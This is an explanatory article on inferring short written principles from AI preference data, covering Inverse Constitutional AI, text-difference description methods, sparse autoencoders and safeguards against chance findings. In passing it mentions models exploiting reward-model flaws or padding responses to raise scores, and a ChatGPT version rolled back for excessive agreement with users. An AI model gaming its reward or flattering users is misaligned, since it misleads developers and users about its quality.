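# Inferring Constitutions from Preference Data: Inverse Constitutional AI and Related Methods

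## What does preference data leave out, and what is an inferred constitution?

Preference data is a record of choices between texts. Developers of AI assistants ask a person or a language model to choose between two responses to the same prompt, and they store the choice. They use many thousands of these choices to train new models and rank existing ones. The stored choices usually come without reasons. An inferred constitution is an attempt to replace the missing reasons with a short list of rules in plain language, such as "select the more concise response". Researchers extract the rules from the choices, and a person or model that applies them should make the same choices again.

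### One choice and its possible reasons

This data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots. In the prompt, a user asks whether the assistant knows who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The annotator, the person who supplied the label, preferred the GPT-4 response, and the pair contains only the prompt, the two responses and that label.

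Accuracy is the most obvious reason to prefer the GPT-4 response, since Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in 2018, but the response is also longer, written in full sentences, and open about what it might have got wrong. An annotator would make the same choice by following "select the factually correct response", "select the more detailed response" or "select the response that admits its limits". More pairs would distinguish some of these rules, for instance pairs in which the accurate response is the shorter one. If the qualities always occur together, though, several sets of rules will fit the choices equally well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that there may be no single rule to find, because an annotator's reasons depend on context and can conflict.

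### How people and AI judges supply the labels

Human annotators read the prompt and both responses and pick one. Developers like this format because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and because most people can tell which of two replies is friendlier even if they can't rate friendliness on a scale. Some datasets also record how strong the preference is, whether a tie means that both responses were good or both bad, or a ranking of more than two responses. Analysts often discard this extra detail. In MultiPref, another public dataset, ties make up about 26% of the annotations after very long texts are removed, and *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training with preference strength, ignores them in both training and evaluation.

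The label also depends on what the annotators were told to look for. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic changed its instructions to crowdworkers. In earlier work, the company had asked them only which response was more harmless. This probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion, since a reply like "I can't answer that" harms nobody. For later comparisons, the researchers told workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. Someone with only the earlier labels would find a preference for evasive answers, but could not tell whether it came from the workers or from their instructions.

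Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most of it came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. If so, some of the disagreement that developers commonly treat as random noise reflects differences in taste or in how annotators understood the question.

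An AI judge is a language model that does the annotator's job faster and at lower cost. Bai and colleagues gave their judge the conversation, an instruction for choosing, and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. They used the probability the model assigned to each letter as the label, so a label could be 0.8 for A instead of a bare choice. Other researchers prompt a model to name the better response. Both methods produce a dataset in the same form as one from human annotators, and it is no easier to interpret.

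### Responses that nobody offered

Besides annotators' reasons, preference data leaves out any preference that the response pairs don't test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) breaks the making of a dataset into three steps: someone writes a prompt, one or more models produce responses, and an annotator chooses between them. It defines the dataset's measurable preferences as the ways the paired responses differ, and its expressed preferences as the differences that predict which response the annotator chooses. If both responses to every prompt are secular, no number of labels will show whether annotators would have preferred a religious one.

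*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is close to the normal situation. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries which responses to everyday chatbot prompts they preferred, and gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely along two axes that social scientists use to compare values across countries, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the human preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of a model's four responses leaned traditional, or none leaned towards security. If an inferred constitution has no principle about faith or family, that is therefore weak evidence that the annotators did not care about either.

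### Six datasets that recur

Most of the research uses a few public datasets. The sizes given here for AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena, PRISM and HH-RLHF come from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024).

AlpacaEval has 648 preference pairs on general instruction-following, each labeled by four annotators. It belongs to a leaderboard of the same name, which uses AI judges to compare models.

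Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a public website where visitors send their own prompts to two models and vote for the better response. Its operators have released several batches of votes, including one of 33,000 and a more recent one of 55,000.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people from many backgrounds and 21 language models, largely about values and controversial issues. It includes the annotators' demographic details, so researchers can compare groups.

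Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") contains about 44,000 conversations on helpfulness and about 42,000 on harmlessness. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers.

Each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs has four human labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, plus a fifth label from GPT-4 Turbo. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used these labels to compare experts, non-experts and an AI judge on the same pairs.

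Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset in response to their own survey. It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses that a model was prompted to make diverse in values. For 44% of the annotations, the annotators also explained their choices in writing, which gives researchers a rare chance to check inferred principles against stated reasons.

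### What developers do with the labels

The first use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers begin by fitting a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. The standard assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has score s_A and response B has score s_B, then

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 1.5 and the Zuma response −0.5, the difference is 2. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that about 88 in 100 annotators would choose the Ramaphosa response. Scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that only the differences between scores are meaningful, because the data consists only of comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices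 as probable as possible under the formula.

The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version, since it may otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

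Neither route reveals the annotators' reasons. In its simplest form, a reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent the text internally. LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, uses 4,096 of these numbers, and none of them has a name. Movva and colleagues write that reward models can accurately predict which response a judge will prefer but give no insight into why.

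The second use of preference data is to rank models. The Bradley–Terry formula works just as well with one score per model as with one score per response, and a few thousand votes between pairs of models are enough to place them on a common scale. A high rank on Chatbot Arena shows that voters chose a model's responses more often than its rivals', but not whether they chose them for accuracy, length or flattery.

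In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues describe two models whose traits caused problems. OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT model in 2025 because it agreed too much with users, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena drew complaints about wordy answers full of emojis. They argue that evaluation by preference votes left such traits implicit, and that developers with tools to measure them would have noticed them sooner.

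### From principles to labels, and back again

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce preference labels. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, one of which is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the results. In the second stage, an AI judge received pairs of responses, each with one principle drawn at random, and chose the response that better satisfied it. This produced 182,831 labelled pairs on harmlessness without human labels for harm. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

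Part of the motive for using written principles was legibility, since a person can read a page of them. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and even when a company publishes them, nobody can feasibly read them all and summarise their combined effect. Bai and colleagues also chose the word "constitution" to emphasise that whoever builds a general AI system ends up choosing some principles to govern it, even if these "remain hidden or implicit".

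If that is right, an ordinary preference dataset also has principles behind it, and Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) tries to infer them from the labels. This reverses Constitutional AI, which starts with written principles and uses them to produce labels. The results of ICAI are short lists, often of fewer than ten rules. AI companies now train their models on documents that are also called constitutions, but those are long and explanatory.

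Findeis and colleagues state the problem as an optimisation:

find the constitution c that maximises agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o stands for the original labels, and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M produces on the same pairs when its prompt contains the constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two labels match. If a constitution of three principles leads the model to the original label on 70 of 100 pairs, agreement is 70%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Later work calls this percentage reconstruction accuracy. Timothy Kostolansky's MIT thesis, written at about the same time as this formulation, also used the name Inverse Constitutional AI, but for a version of the problem that derives principles from preferences without reconstructing the labels from those principles.

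The limit n on the number of principles prevents a constitution from having one rule for every pair. Such a constitution could reproduce the dataset perfectly, but it would be as unreadable as the labels. The limit makes the task one of compression, and some loss is certain because a few sentences will not capture everything that went into thousands of human decisions.

M also matters, because the formula measures how well a particular model performs when given the list. If a list contains both "select the more concise response" and "select the more detailed response", the model has to choose which to follow when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, and that researchers should evaluate the list together with whatever applies it.

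### Three purposes

People use inferred constitutions to audit annotators, compress preferences into reusable rules, and detect hidden biases. Each purpose requires a different kind of correctness, so a constitution can succeed at one and fail at another. Suppose the principle "select the longer response" fits most of the labels in a dataset.

An auditor wants to know what criteria the annotators used. If the annotators were looking for thoroughness, and thorough responses tend to be long, then "select the longer response" is the wrong answer however well it fits the data. High agreement with the annotations cannot rule out this mistake. Findeis and colleagues say that their constitutions correlate with the annotations, but do not claim that these reconstruct anyone's reasoning. Their software displays a warning about this every time it generates a constitution.

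The annotators' reasons matter less to someone who wants reusable rules, perhaps to label new data cheaply or to adapt an assistant to one user. Those rules have to give the right answer on pairs that no annotator has seen. "Select the longer response" works as long as the longer responses are also the more thorough ones. It may stop working once a developer trains a model on the rule, because the model can then raise its score by padding its responses.

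To reveal a bias, a principle only has to describe a real pattern that is common enough to matter. It doesn't have to be anyone's reason for choosing a response or reproduce the rest of the labels. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature from annotators' choices even if the feature didn't cause those choices. For example, some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues extracted from AlpacaEval favoured verbose or redundant responses. The annotators probably never consciously followed such a rule, but a model trained on their labels could still learn to write that way.

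## How can a language model describe the difference between two sets of texts?

To infer a constitution, a person or a model must first suggest candidate principles, such as "select the more concise response", that can then be checked against a set of choices. Researchers who extract principles borrow their approach from a more general problem in text analysis, which is to find a sentence that is true of more texts in one collection than in another. If one collection holds the responses that annotators preferred and the other holds the responses they rejected, that sentence is a candidate principle.

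### Propose, then verify

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) divided the work between two language models. The first, the proposer, was a version of GPT-3. Its prompt contained five texts from each collection, followed by the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 might complete with "is more positive". The prompt had little room for more texts, so each hypothesis was based on very little evidence. The researchers therefore repeated the step with many different samples to gather 60 hypotheses for each comparison. They drew some samples from the texts that a separate classifier could most confidently assign to one collection.

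The second model, the verifier, tested every hypothesis on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. It judged whether the first text fitted the hypothesis better than the second, then repeated the test with the texts swapped to cancel out any tendency to favour one position. The system returned the five highest-scoring hypotheses.

If a hypothesis h is simply true or false of each text, this ranking is the same as ranking by the difference in how often h holds:

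V(h) = (share of texts in A for which h is true) − (share of texts in B for which h is true).

Suppose we have 100 reviews of hotel A and 100 of hotel B, and "complains about noise" is true of 46 reviews of A and 18 of B. Then V = 0.46 − 0.18 = 0.28, and the pairwise score is (1 + V)/2 = 0.64. This means that someone given one random review of each hotel would tell them apart correctly 64% of the time if they guessed that the one complaining about noise was about A. When both reviews or neither complained, they would toss a coin. Suppose also that "mentions breakfast" is true of 71 reviews of A and 65 of B, and "mentions a broken lift" is true of 6 and 0. Both have a V of 0.06, although every review that mentions a broken lift is about A, while mentioning breakfast is almost no evidence of which hotel a review is about.

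Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 datasets that sort texts into two classes, one of which people had already described. The researchers rated the system's five best descriptions for each dataset without knowing which version of the system had produced them. They counted a success if at least one of the five meant the same as a human description or something close to it.

| Version | Successes out of 54 | Share |
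|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters), no verifier | 4 | 7% |
| The same model with a verifier | 17 | 31% |
| The same model, fine-tuned, with a verifier | 33 | 61% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), fine-tuned, with a verifier | 41 | 76% |

For fine-tuning, the researchers assembled 302 hypotheses with example texts, most of them written by GPT-3 and checked by crowdworkers. A control version that could only repeat those 302 hypotheses succeeded on 10 datasets, so memorisation does not explain the improvement. The researchers did not systematically test a fine-tuned proposer without a verifier, so it is unclear how much the verifier adds after fine-tuning.

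Some of the system's descriptions were better than the human ones. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews, which matches how the dataset's creators had collected them. In a collection of text messages, it found that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then took ten of their own work messages that contained links and ran them through a classifier trained on that collection. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but marked none as spam after the researchers removed the links. Inferred principles can reveal the same kind of unintended pattern in preference labels.

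### True but beside the point

Two sets of texts can differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may not interest the user. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added a goal written by the user, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". They called the task D5.

D5 scores a description on validity and relevance separately. Validity is the difference V from the hotel example, but instead of a yes or no for each text, it uses the average of three crowdworkers' ratings of how certain they are that the description fits. Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2. Suppose a teacher wants to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones. The description "achieves higher scores" is perfectly valid but irrelevant, whereas "writes in first person" would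 be relevant but might be false.

The researchers built two benchmarks. One of them, SynD5, has 300 artificial problems, each with a known answer and a decoy. For example, the texts in one collection might all be in English and mostly about sport, while those in the other are all in French and mostly about art. If the goal is to find a difference in topic, "is in English" is wrong even though it's the clearest difference. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system found the right answer in 27% of problems when it had both the goal and a verifier. Accuracy fell to 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier and 5% without either.

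OpenD5 has 675 real problems with no known answers, covering texts from airline reviews to political speeches. On a sample of these, the researchers gave the top relevance rating to 79% of the hypotheses proposed with the goal and 52% of those proposed without it. A goal clearly helps a model propose relevant hypotheses, but the low scores on SynD5 suggest that models of that generation often missed a difference even when given a goal.

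### Descriptions that work as a set

D5 tests each description on its own, so it can return the same finding twice. For one set of airline reviews, it returned one description about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. Both may be valid, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. In a constitution limited to a few principles, such repetition would take up space needed for other principles.

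*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by fitting all the descriptions together in one statistical model. Each description becomes a feature that equals 1 if the description is true of a text and 0 if it isn't. In the version that separates classes of text, the model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that equal 1, as in ordinary logistic regression. But the algorithm also has to find the features themselves, each defined by a sentence.

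Standard optimisation can't adjust a sentence in small steps, so the algorithm first works with embeddings, long lists of numbers that each capture much of a text's meaning. It replaces each unknown sentence with a direction in the space of embeddings and adjusts that direction gradually until it fits the data well. It then sorts sample texts by how far they lie along the direction, asks a language model what the texts at one end have in common, and uses the answer as the sentence. Finally, it repeatedly tries to replace the least useful sentence with a better one.

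The researchers tested the method on datasets where the true descriptions were known. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the texts picked out by the recovered sentences matched those picked out by the true ones. When grouping texts by topic, the full method averaged 0.64, while prompting a language model to suggest descriptions averaged 0.27. When separating labelled classes, the full method scored 0.73 and prompting scored 0.51. The recovered sentences were still sometimes redundant, and checking every candidate against every text was slow.

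Zhong and colleagues also applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena. They gave it the users' prompts, labelled by whether the voter had preferred Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Opus. Llama did better when the prompt asked "an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse on technical questions and prompts containing code. The analysis shows which kinds of prompts each model wins on, but it can't explain what voters liked about the responses because it didn't include them.

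### Traits that identify a model and traits that people like

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) looked for "vibes", which are axes such as "formal to friendly" on which two models' answers to the same prompt can differ. To be useful, a vibe must be one that different judges agree on, that separates the two models, and that helps predict which response users prefer.

VibeCheck first has GPT-4o read small batches of prompts, each with both models' responses, and suggest axes on which the responses differ. Two cheaper AI judges then decide which response in each pair is higher on each axis. Each judge gets every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops an axis if the judges barely agree on it or if neither model is consistently higher. GPT-4o then suggests new axes based on the pairs in which the remaining ones fail to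 identify the models. Two simple classifiers use the final verdicts as features, one to predict which model wrote which response and the other to predict which response the user preferred.

On Chatbot Arena votes between Llama-3-70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, VibeCheck identified the model with 80% accuracy and the preferred response with 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Llama's responses were friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and examples, and included less commentary on ethics. Voters tended to like most of these traits, which may help explain why Llama ranked close to models that scored higher on standard tests.

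For comparison, Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten common ways in which chatbot responses differ, without showing it any of the data. Those ten axes identified the model less often than VibeCheck's did, only 72% of the time, but predicted preferences just as well, with 61% accuracy. One likely reason is that VibeCheck looks for new axes in the examples where it misidentifies the model, not in those where it mispredicts the vote, and a trait can reliably identify a model without having much effect on which response people prefer.

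VibeCheck can also miss the traits that matter most. In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and noted the differences. VibeCheck recovered most of these, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. If users prefer accurate answers, and those answers also sound more engaging, VibeCheck may attribute the preference to tone. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

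### Sparse autoencoders or prompting?

More recent methods often begin with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features, many of which people can name. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced one such method, HypotheSAEs. It trains an autoencoder on all the texts, uses a regression to pick the features that best predict a label, and then prompts a language model to name each chosen feature from texts in which it is strongly or weakly active. Because the regression finds the statistical pattern in the whole dataset, the language model doesn't have to spot it in a handful of examples.

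The method can go wrong if the name doesn't match the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the damage:

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ.

S, the separation score, is the gap in the average label between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. δ measures how much the name and the feature disagree about which texts have the property. A predictive feature with an accurate name therefore gives a predictive description. S also treats rare properties differently than V does. In the hotel example, all 6 reviews that mention a broken lift are about hotel A, compared with 94 of the other 194, so S is about 0.52. For breakfast, S is only 0.07.

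Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. On texts set aside for testing, 45 of the 60 hypotheses made a statistically significant contribution to predicting the label, compared with 24 for the method from *Explaining Datasets in Words* and 20 for HypoGeniC, which relies on prompting alone. The exception was restaurant reviews, where HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29, compared with about $70 for the method from *Explaining Datasets in Words* and $11 for HypoGeniC.

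*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several chatbots' responses to the same prompts and found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question more often than nine other leading models. The sparse autoencoder found larger differences in how often behaviors appeared than prompting a language model did, and prompting cost two to eight times as much.

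Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, object that a difference in frequency mixes up two things: how often a description applies to a pair of responses and, when it does, how often it points to the right model. They measure the two separately. For a principle, the first is its coverage and the second its principle accuracy. For one test model, which had been trained on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of pairs but pointed to the right model in all of them.

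On these measures, an improved prompting method did about as well as the autoencoder. Prompting was the only method to detect that the model trained on risky advice wrote far shorter responses, averaging 68 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 496. When one version of Gemini used more tables than another, prompting produced "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder's output listed more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. Someone writing a constitution would usually want the first description. The autoencoder's version is more useful for finding small formatting habits that a summary would miss.

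The evidence therefore favours autoencoders only for some purposes. They take little compute on large collections and have done well at finding many separate patterns, while prompting gives descriptions closer to the rules a person might write. HypotheSAEs' large lead also came from a comparison using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and better language models should help prompting more than they help autoencoders.

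### Why preference pairs are harder

If we put all the preferred responses in one set and all the rejected ones in another before running any of these methods, we lose the information about which responses answered the same prompt. The 2022 verifier, for instance, compared random texts from the two sets. It could therefore be checking whether a recipe is more concise than an essay on the French Revolution, when the annotator had compared two recipes.

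Preference pairs also lack the differences that are easiest to find. Film reviews and plot summaries differ in nearly every sentence, but two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a language and often most of their content. The remaining differences are usually ones of degree. For example, a 200-word response is long or short only relative to the other response.

Suppose that in 100 preference pairs, 40 preferred responses and 34 rejected ones contain a numbered list. If we compare the preferred and rejected responses as two separate sets, V is only 0.06. Now suppose that both responses have a list in 30 pairs, only the preferred one does in 10, and only the rejected one does in 4. The rule "select the response with a numbered list" then applies to 14 pairs and is right in 10 of them, or 71%. That is a fairly strong preference within a small part of the data, though 14 pairs are too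 few to be sure of it.

Movva and colleagues studied pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown different readers different headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which headline drew more clicks. The researchers subtracted one headline's features from the other's, which cancelled out whatever the two had in common. The same subtraction works for features of preferred and rejected responses. Inverse Constitutional AI compares the pair more directly, by giving a language model both responses and prompting it to suggest what could explain the choice.

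Even within pairs, a rule may hold for some prompts and reverse for others. Dunlap and colleagues found that humour was associated with winning votes on writing prompts and with losing votes on science and coding prompts. Averaged over all these prompts, humour could appear not to matter. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to such cases. The researcher names conditions, and the regression takes them into account when it selects features, but the researcher still has to guess which conditions matter.

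### Guarding against chance findings

A method that tries many descriptions will find some that fit by luck. If 60 useless hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, three will pass on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. Selecting the hypothesis with the highest score also tends to exaggerate how well it fits. With 100 texts in each pile and 60 unrelated hypotheses that are each true of half the texts in both, the best one will typically have a sample V of about 0.16, although its true V is zero.

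The first safeguard is to test hypotheses on texts that were not used to suggest or select them. D5 divides each collection into an exploration half and a validation half for this reason. The two sets must not share texts. Upworthy had reused some headlines in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues kept every headline from appearing in both their training and test data. Preference datasets need the same care with repeated prompts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) goes further by taking its candidate concepts from an autoencoder trained on a separate body of text, then testing them formally on the texts of interest.

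Testing many hypotheses can produce false findings even on fresh data, so researchers also make the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. With 20 hypotheses per dataset, Movva and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it can discard many real ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. To hold that share to 10% across 20 tests, researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.100. They then accept the largest p-value that is below its threshold, along with all the smaller ones. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) combines this procedure with blind testing, in which an AI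 judge receives a hypothesis and one new text, without being told which of two models wrote it, and scores how well the hypothesis points to one of them.

In D5, Zhong and colleagues could afford to have crowdworkers check only 21 of their 3,296 candidate discoveries. Thirteen remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 10% level. The researchers had chosen the 21 partly for their likelihood of passing, so this success rate of about 60% can't be extended to all the candidates.

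Neither safeguard corrects a verifier's consistent errors, since it will repeat them on new texts. When D5 compared reviews of Air Canada with those of its low-cost subsidiary, the AI verifier estimated the difference for "mentions lack of legroom" at 0.38, while crowdworkers reading validation texts estimated it at 0.16. Part of that gap may come from chance in the exploration half, where the verifier made its estimate, and part may come from the verifier's errors. Checking a sample of its verdicts by hand is the only way to tell the two causes apart.

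## How does Inverse Constitutional AI turn choices into principles?

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) applies the propose-and-verify approach to preference pairs. A language model reads the pairs one at a time and writes principles that could explain each choice. An AI judge then applies the principles to all the pairs, and the algorithm keeps the principles that most often point to the response the annotator preferred. Findeis and colleagues compare this with rule learning, an older field of machine learning in which programs generate candidate rules and count the cases each one fits. ICAI's rules are ordinary sentences, so non-experts can easily read and edit them, but a language model has to interpret them.

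The algorithm has five steps. It generates candidate principles, clusters them, draws one from each cluster, tests these on the pairs and filters out the weak ones. To see how this works, suppose that an annotator has compared eight pairs of responses from a household assistant:

| Pair | Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long should I boil an egg? | The time, in one sentence | The time, after a paragraph about eggs |
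| 2 | Can I eat rice that sat out overnight? | An explanation of the risk of food poisoning | "Yes, if you reheat it" |
| 3 | How do I get wine out of a carpet? | Four short numbered steps | The same steps in a long paragraph |
| 4 | Can I mix bleach and vinegar? | "No, that makes chlorine gas" | A long account of what each one cleans |
| 5 | What should I call my cat? | One name and a joke | A numbered list of twenty names |
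| 6 | How do I repot a cactus? | Numbered steps and a warning about the spines | One sentence |
| 7 | What is a leap year? | Two sentences | Five paragraphs |
| 8 | What do I write in my boss's birthday card? | One warm line | A long formal message |

### Generating candidates

In the generation step, the language model receives one pair, with the preferred response marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choice. By default, ICAI uses two different prompts for each pair, each asking for several principles. The wording of these prompts affects whether the principles are general or specific, and whether they describe qualities to reward or faults to avoid. GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the models that Findeis and colleagues used, struggled to write both positive and negative rules from a single prompt.

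Because the model is given only one pair, it can't determine which differences will recur in other pairs. For the bleach question, it might propose both "select the response that warns about a danger" and "select the response that mentions chlorine gas", and either would explain the choice. ICAI therefore collects many candidates and selects among them in later steps. Findeis and colleagues also tried giving the model five pairs at once and prompting it for ten principles, which helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

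If the model writes two candidate principles for each household pair, it produces 16. Suppose six are about brevity, three about a friendly tone, two about warnings, two about numbered lists, two about detail and one about chlorine gas.

### Clustering the candidates and drawing one from each cluster

Many of these candidates mean nearly the same thing. For example, "select the shorter response" and "select the response that avoids padding" would probably get similar votes, so testing both would be wasteful. ICAI therefore computes an embedding of each candidate and uses these to sort the candidates into k clusters with the standard k-means algorithm. K-means starts with k centre points, assigns each candidate to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its candidates, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. ICAI then keeps one randomly chosen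 principle from each cluster and discards the rest.

These two steps mainly save money. The test requires one vote for each principle on each pair, so cutting the household candidates from 16 to six would reduce the number of votes from 128 to 48. In a larger study of biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, which comes to 400,000 votes.

The choice of k also determines which principles ICAI tests. With k set to 6, the household candidates could form one cluster for each of the six themes. With k set to 5, k-means might put the chlorine principle in the same cluster as the two about warnings. The random draw would then pick the chlorine principle one time in three, and in that case ICAI would never test the more useful rule about dangers. Findeis and colleagues found it important to allow plenty of clusters for this reason. Some duplicates then get through, but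 a later step can remove them.

### Testing the principles on every pair

In the testing step, an AI judge receives a pair of responses and a batch of principles. For each principle, it picks the response that fits better or marks the principle as not relevant. The algorithm then compares these votes with the annotator's labels. Batching saves money because the judge reads each pair of long responses once per batch instead of once per principle. The votes within a batch may influence each other, but Findeis and colleagues judged them reliable enough on their data.

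The household principles might get the following votes. A tick means the vote matches the annotator's label, a cross means it doesn't, and a dash means the principle doesn't apply.

| Select the response that… | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more concise | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| warns about a danger | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| is friendlier | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
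| uses a numbered list | – | – | ✓ | – | ✗ | ✓ | – | – |
| mentions chlorine gas | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| is more detailed | ✗ | ✓ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

The rice and cactus pairs gave the model good reason to suggest "is more detailed", but the other pairs are strong evidence against it.

### Filtering and ranking

ICAI discards any principle with at least as many incorrect votes as correct ones. It also discards principles that apply to too few pairs, by default less than 10% of the data, because these are unlikely to be useful elsewhere. It ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

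With only eight pairs, a principle that applies to a single pair has a coverage of 12.5% and would pass the default threshold. Raising the threshold to 25% for this small example gives the following ranking:

| Select the response that… | Correct | Incorrect | Net score | Coverage | Principle accuracy | Result if n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more concise | 6 | 2 | +4 | 100% | 75% | Kept |
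| warns about a danger | 3 | 0 | +3 | 37.5% | 100% | Kept |
| is friendlier | 2 | 0 | +2 | 25% | 100% | Kept |
| uses a numbered list | 2 | 1 | +1 | 37.5% | 67% | Ranked too low |
| mentions chlorine gas | 1 | 0 | +1 | 12.5% | 100% | Applies to too few pairs |
| is more detailed | 2 | 5 | −3 | 87.5% | 29% | Wrong too often |

Conciseness comes first even though it has two errors and the principle about dangers has none. For N pairs, the net score combines coverage and accuracy as follows:

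net score = N × coverage × (2 × principle accuracy − 1).

For conciseness, the formula gives 8 × 1 × (1.5 − 1) = 4. The formula favours broad principles. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, a principle that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time scores +100, while one that applies to 120 pairs and is right 90% of the time scores +96. This ranking suits someone summarising the whole dataset in a few lines, but an auditor looking for a strong bias in a small part of the data would care more about the narrower principle.

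A useless principle can get a high net score by luck. In their main experiments on AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from only 65 pairs. If a principle applies to all 65 and has a 50% chance of being right on each, then about one time in six it will be right on at least 37 and score +9 or more. It would then outrank a principle that applied to seven pairs and was right on all seven. ICAI has no significance test to prevent this, so the main safeguard is to try the finished constitution on new pairs. Findeis and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval but had too few pairs to do it for the individual users and demographic groups they studied.

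Inverse Constitutional AI usually sets n, the number of principles in the constitution, to five. On artificial data built from three known rules, performance improved up to five principles and changed little after that. Three principles would have been enough in theory, but only if each one captured a different rule. A larger n leaves room for narrower principles but also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data.

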